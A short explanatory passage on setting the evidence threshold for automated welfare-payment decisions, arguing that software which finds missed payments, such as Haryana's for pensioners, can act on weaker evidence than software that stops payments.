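If wrongly withholding a payment is three times as bad as wrongly making one, an agency should pay anybody who is more than 25% likely to be eligible. Software that finds people who are missing out on payments, as Haryana's did for more than 100,000 pensioners, can therefore act on much weaker evidence than software that stops payments. The agency would have to promise not to reclaim payments that it started by mistake, or people who never applied could end up owing money.
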